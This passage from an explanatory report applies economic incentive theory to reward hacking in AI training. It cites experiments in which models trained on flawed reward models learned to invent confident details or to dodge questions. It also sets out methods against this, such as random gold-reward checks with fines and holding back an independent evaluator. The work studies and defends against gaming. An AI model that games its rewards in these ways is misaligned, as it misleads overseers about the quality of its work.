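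Before anyone games the score, it equals quality, so the engine gives it a weight of 1. Once owners respond, that weight produces a mean squared error of 1, the same as ignoring the scores. The engine can refit the weight to new data each time owners respond. This process can settle at a weight of 0.68, which best fits the data it produces and gives an error of 0.318.

A weight of 0.59 does better than 0.68, with an error of 0.289. Lowering the weight reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. The lowest error achievable with the scores falls from 0.318 to 0.258, and underweighting them adds back only 0.031. Some reduction from 0.68 always helps, because a small one adds negligible error from underweighting and the gain from less gaming is larger.

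The engine has to commit to a weight of 0.59, because the data would justify 0.74 at the level of gaming that 0.59 produces. If owners expect the engine to raise the weight later, they will game more. Frankel and Kartik note that Ian Ball found a similar result for scores that combine several measures, under certain conditions.

A developer who repeatedly refits a blend to the newest model's outputs faces the same problem and should give the proxy less weight than the latest fit gives it. A developer can commit to the lower weight more easily than a search engine can, because weights chosen after training don't affect a finished model. The developer can train with the lower weight and then estimate the model's quality with the higher one. This stops working if the developer also uses the higher weight to train the next version.

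In this model, scores lose information because sites differ in how well they can game them. If every site could raise its score by the same amount, the engine could subtract that amount.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

Another response to gaming is to hide which measure will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted civil service candidates to study every subject because they couldn't predict the questions. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends considering secrecy and randomization, but warns that secrecy can make people distrust a metric.

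In the model of Ederer and colleagues, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the worker knows the weights in advance, no set of linear contracts can get both types of worker, whichever task they find easier, to put effort into both tasks. The employer can instead announce two sets of weights, one favoring each task, and choose between them at random after the work is done. A risk-averse worker then balances the tasks to avoid being paid mainly for the one they neglected.

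Hiding the weights from the worker makes pay riskier, so the employer has to pay more. Ederer and colleagues prove that known weights are better if the worker has no private information, if risk aversion is too weak, or if balanced effort isn't valuable enough to the employer.

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average score regardless of how much the score varies, so random weights don't encourage balance. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a patch is scored on tests or readability. One patch would score 50 on both, and another would score 90 on tests and 14 on readability. The second patch averages 52, so training favors it, just as it would with a fixed equal-weight blend, but with noisier scores.

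The developer can discourage lopsided patches by taking the square root of each score. The balanced patch then averages 7.1 and the lopsided one 6.6. Averaging the two square roots for every patch has the same effect without the noise. Choosing a measure at random still saves money when one measure is expensive.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory directly to AI. They assume that an output has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the model has limited resources and responds to the evaluation. A fraction λ of the model's behavior follows the evaluation, and the rest follows the developer's real goals. They prove that the model then puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

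Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its proper weight, and λ = 0.5. The model then gives the covered quality its full weight but the other only half. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model splits its effort 80–20 instead of 50–50, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23%.

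Wang and Huang define the *distortion index* of a quality as its weight in the model's behavior divided by its true value. A developer may be able to calculate this index before release by computing how a reward model's score changes with each quality, but the true values still have to come from experts or users.

They also argue that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters as models use more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools create 19 qualities and 100 tools create 1,090. One check per tool then covers 53% of the qualities for 10 tools but only 9% for 100. This count weights every quality equally, though many interactions may hardly matter.

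The proof doesn't help with choosing weights. Evaluation can only do harm in the proof's setting, because a model that ignored the evaluation (λ = 0) would already allocate its effort perfectly. The core model also has no noise. A reviewer who judges a whole patch responds to all of its qualities at once, including interactions that nobody has listed, so a noisy but valid measure avoids the gap that the proof relies on.

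### Do trained models behave like the agents in these models?

The theory applies even if a model in training doesn't understand its incentives. Wang and Huang require only that the model behave as if it maximizes some combination of the evaluation and the real goals. A KL penalty supplies the theory's quadratic penalty on effort, since shifting a normally distributed feature of the outputs by t standard deviations adds ½t² nats of KL divergence.

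*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models learn the particular behavior a proxy rewards. The researchers trained copies of one small model against two reward models that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Neither reward model could distinguish correct facts from incorrect ones. One gave higher scores to confident details, while the other came to favor answers that avoided the question.

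The researchers then asked the models about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. The starting model invented details in 83% of its answers. Training against the first reward model raised this to 97%, and training against the second lowered it to 17%. But the model trained against the second reward model left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% for the starting model.

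Neither reward model scored responses much higher for repeating a user's mistaken suggestion, and training barely changed how often models repeated one. The two-measure model predicts this because gaming effort is gp, so training increases a fault that the proxy rewards but not one that it merely fails to penalize (g = 0).

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of g. In the two-measure model, training on the proxy alone raises the proxy 1 + g² times as much as the target. Across four pairings of models and reward models, between 41% and 66% of the final rise in the proxy had no matching rise in the gold reward, which corresponds to g² between about 0.7 and 1.9.

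Gaming can grow stronger during training. In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600, so g² rose from 0.08 to 0.64. If k were 0.25, the proxy's best share of the weight would fall from 77% to 28%. A developer can make the same estimate by training briefly on the proxy alone and buying a batch of reviews before and after.

### What noise costs without risk aversion

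The parameter k is harder to interpret, because it includes the worker's aversion to risk and a trained model has none. Holmstrom and Milgrom state that risk aversion isn't essential to their analysis. In training, noise is harmful because it makes updates less accurate, so the developer has to accept worse results or collect more samples.

The two-measure formula still holds after this change. Suppose training estimates the benefit of real effort from N reviews, each with noise variance s². The error in the estimate then has variance s²/N. The valid measure's weight v multiplies that error, so the assistant misses its intended effort by a random amount with variance v²s²/N. Because the benefit of effort a is a − ½a², this lowers the average gain by ½v²s²/N.

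That is the earlier noise penalty with k = s²/N. Noise also makes training strengthen or weaken irrelevant features at random, and each such feature adds the same amount to k. In practice, k also depends on the training method, so a developer would have to estimate it by repeating short runs with different numbers of reviews.

Under this interpretation, a developer can lower k by buying more reviews. With g² = 1, quadrupling the number of reviews reduces k from 0.25 to 0.0625, which lowers the proxy's best share from 20% to 6% and raises the gain from 0.417 to 0.472. Adding the proxy to the original reviews raised the gain only from 0.400 to 0.417.

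### Replacing the proxy on a random share of outputs

A developer who can't have every training output reviewed can check a random few and replace the proxy's scores on those with scores from the valid measure. Without a further penalty, checking 5% of outputs gives the same average reward as a blend with 5% of the weight on the valid measure. Wang and colleagues tested such checks, with and without penalties, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models.

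In the runs with fines, a checked output received its gold reward minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The proxy overrated 10% of the starting model's outputs by more than that tolerance. The fine was proportional to the excess, and the checking rate times the fine per unit of excess was always 1. The researchers tested checking rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, with fines of 50, 20 and 5 per unit respectively.

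These settings give nearly the same average incentive. Let G be an output's gold reward, D the amount by which the proxy overrates it, τ the tolerance and q the rate of checking. Above the tolerance, the average reward is

(1 − q)(G + D) + qG − (D − τ) = G + τ − qD.

Raising D therefore never pays on average, whatever the rate. A learner with unlimited samples should behave much the same in all three cases.

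The table shows results after 600 updates of 512 outputs each. The win rate is how often two judges from an unrelated model family preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Outputs checked | Fine per unit | Gold scores used | Win rate | Proxy gain without matching gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 6,000 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | None | 15,000 | 68.0% | 37% |
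| 5% | 20 | 15,000 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 61,000 | 71.4% | 11% |
| All | None | 307,000 | 75.7% | −26% |

With the expected fine held fixed, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in checking (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare checks with large fines hardly improved on no checks. Checking 5% of outputs with fines achieved nearly half the improvement from using the gold reward throughout, with a twentieth as many gold scores. The exact fraction is uncertain because there were only three runs at 5% and two with the full gold reward.

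Large fines probably did so little because they made the updates erratic. Suppose an output exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. If 2% of outputs are checked, the fine is 25 when this output is checked and zero otherwise. If 20% are checked, the fine is 2.5. The average fine is 0.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 3.5 at the 2% rate and 1.0 at the 20% rate, so averaging out the noise takes about 12 times as many outputs at the lower rate.

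The training method compared each answer's reward with the average for seven other answers to the same prompt. A fine of 25 on one answer therefore made each of the others look about 3.6 points better than it was, and a few fined answers could dominate an update. The most extreme difference from the average was −28.7 with a 2% check rate, −7.5 with a 20% rate and −1.3 with no checks.

More checking also put more gold reward into training, which might explain some of the improvement. Checking 5% of outputs without fines raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, so Wang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the fines. They didn't test checking 20% of outputs without fines, which would have separated the two explanations better.

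Another method was to check outputs that one proxy scored much higher than another did. Its win rate of 73.1% was the best of the partial methods, but it checked about 8% of outputs instead of the planned 5%. Per check, it was about as effective as random checking at 5%. Two remedies that needed no gold scores did worse than the proxy alone. A length penalty gave 60.4%, and training on the lower of two proxies' scores gave 61.4%.

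The models in these experiments had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the tests of checking used just one model with one proxy. The gold reward also had no noise, because a reward model always gives the same output the same score. Human reviews would add noise to that from random checking, so a developer using them would probably need more checks or smaller fines.

### Losing a neutral evaluator

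Once a developer trains on a valid measure, a high score on it is less reliable evidence of quality. For example, the 2% checks seemed to work well when judged by the gold reward, since they halved the share of the proxy's gain that had no matching gold gain, but the independent judges found almost no improvement. The average gold reward was about the same with 2% checks as with 5% checks, although the win rates differed by nearly 4 points.

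Wang and colleagues had planned for this by using the judges' preferences as their main result. Before training, the judges agreed with the gold reward on about 85% of comparisons, so the two measured much the same thing, but no model had trained on the judges' verdicts.

The coding company also needs to keep one measure out of the training reward, even if adding it would improve the blend. Training on maintainers' reviews may teach the assistant to exploit any bias the maintainers share, and new reviewers with the same instructions may have that bias too, so their reviews might miss the problem. A better check is a measure with different faults, such as how many bugs users report or how often programmers later rewrite the assistant's code.
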